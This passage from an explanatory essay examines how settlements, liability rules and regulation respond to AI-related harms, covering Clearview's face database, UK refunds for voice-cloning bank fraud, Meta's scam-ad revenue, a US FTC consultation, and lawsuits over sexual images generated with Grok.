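Neither settlement required Clearview to delete its database, which grew from about three billion images in 2020 to more than 50 billion by 2024. The law limited who could search the database, which probably protected some people from stalkers and curious employers, but it did not stop Clearview from collecting more images. Even if Clearview paid all the European fines, they would come to about a fifth of a cent per image.

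Facebook had much more to lose because it had users, offices and money in the United States. It agreed to pay $650 million under the same Illinois law for making face templates without consent, and the threat of further lawsuits may have contributed to its decision to delete those templates worldwide. A law that allows large damages seems to work best against companies with too much at stake in the country to leave.

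### Who pays for fraud?

Liability rules determine who bears the loss after a harm. If a company has to pay, it has a reason to prevent the next case, and the economic theory discussed earlier suggests placing liability on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Since October 2024, for example, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricked into sending a bank transfer.

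Suppose the illustrator's mother lives in Leeds, hears her daughter's cloned voice on the phone and transfers £5,000. Her bank normally has to refund her within five working days, though it may deduct up to £100. The bank then recovers half of the refund from the firm that held the fraudster's account, which gives that firm a reason to close accounts that criminals use. She can lose her claim if she was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable. The refund limit is £85,000, and the rules don't cover cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency or transfers abroad.

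The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rules, reported that in the first nine months firms returned 88% of the money lost in the cases the rules cover, up from about two-thirds under the earlier voluntary scheme. This benefits victims substantially, and they need no technical skill because they only have to report the fraud to their own bank.

There is less evidence that the rules prevented fraud. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, losses to this kind of fraud rose 12% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The number of cases fell, so the average loss per case rose by a fifth or more. The rules might have stopped many small frauds while criminals concentrated on larger ones, or they might have had little effect. Losses might also have grown faster without them. The figures don't separate out cases that involved AI, so they can't show whether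 voice cloning has become less profitable.

Reimbursement also leaves out the platforms where many frauds begin. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta's internal documents projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. If even a small part of it was accurate, a bank that refunds a customer may be paying for a fraud that earned the platform money. That month, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would let banks recover refunds from a platform that had been told about fraudulent content and left it up.

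The United States may take a different route. On 24 September 2026, the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, according to Newsroom America. It is considering action against advertising systems that may make such scams worse. These systems show each advert to the people most likely to respond, so someone who clicks on an advert for one fake investment may see many more. The FTC hasn't yet decided to propose anything, so there is no effect to measure. A rule about adverts would also not cover the call to the illustrator's mother, which impersonates a private person and needs no advert.

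Companies that make image generators may face liability too. The Minnesota filing lists a class action by five children, suits by two Arkansas families and a suit by a British member of parliament, all over sexual images made with Grok. According to the filing, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. xAI has also begun suing users who it says got around Grok's safeguards. The sum suggests the company takes the lawsuits seriously, but it doesn't show that Grok makes fewer such images because of them. Each case also needs a victim who knows about the image, can link it to Grok and is willing to describe it in court.
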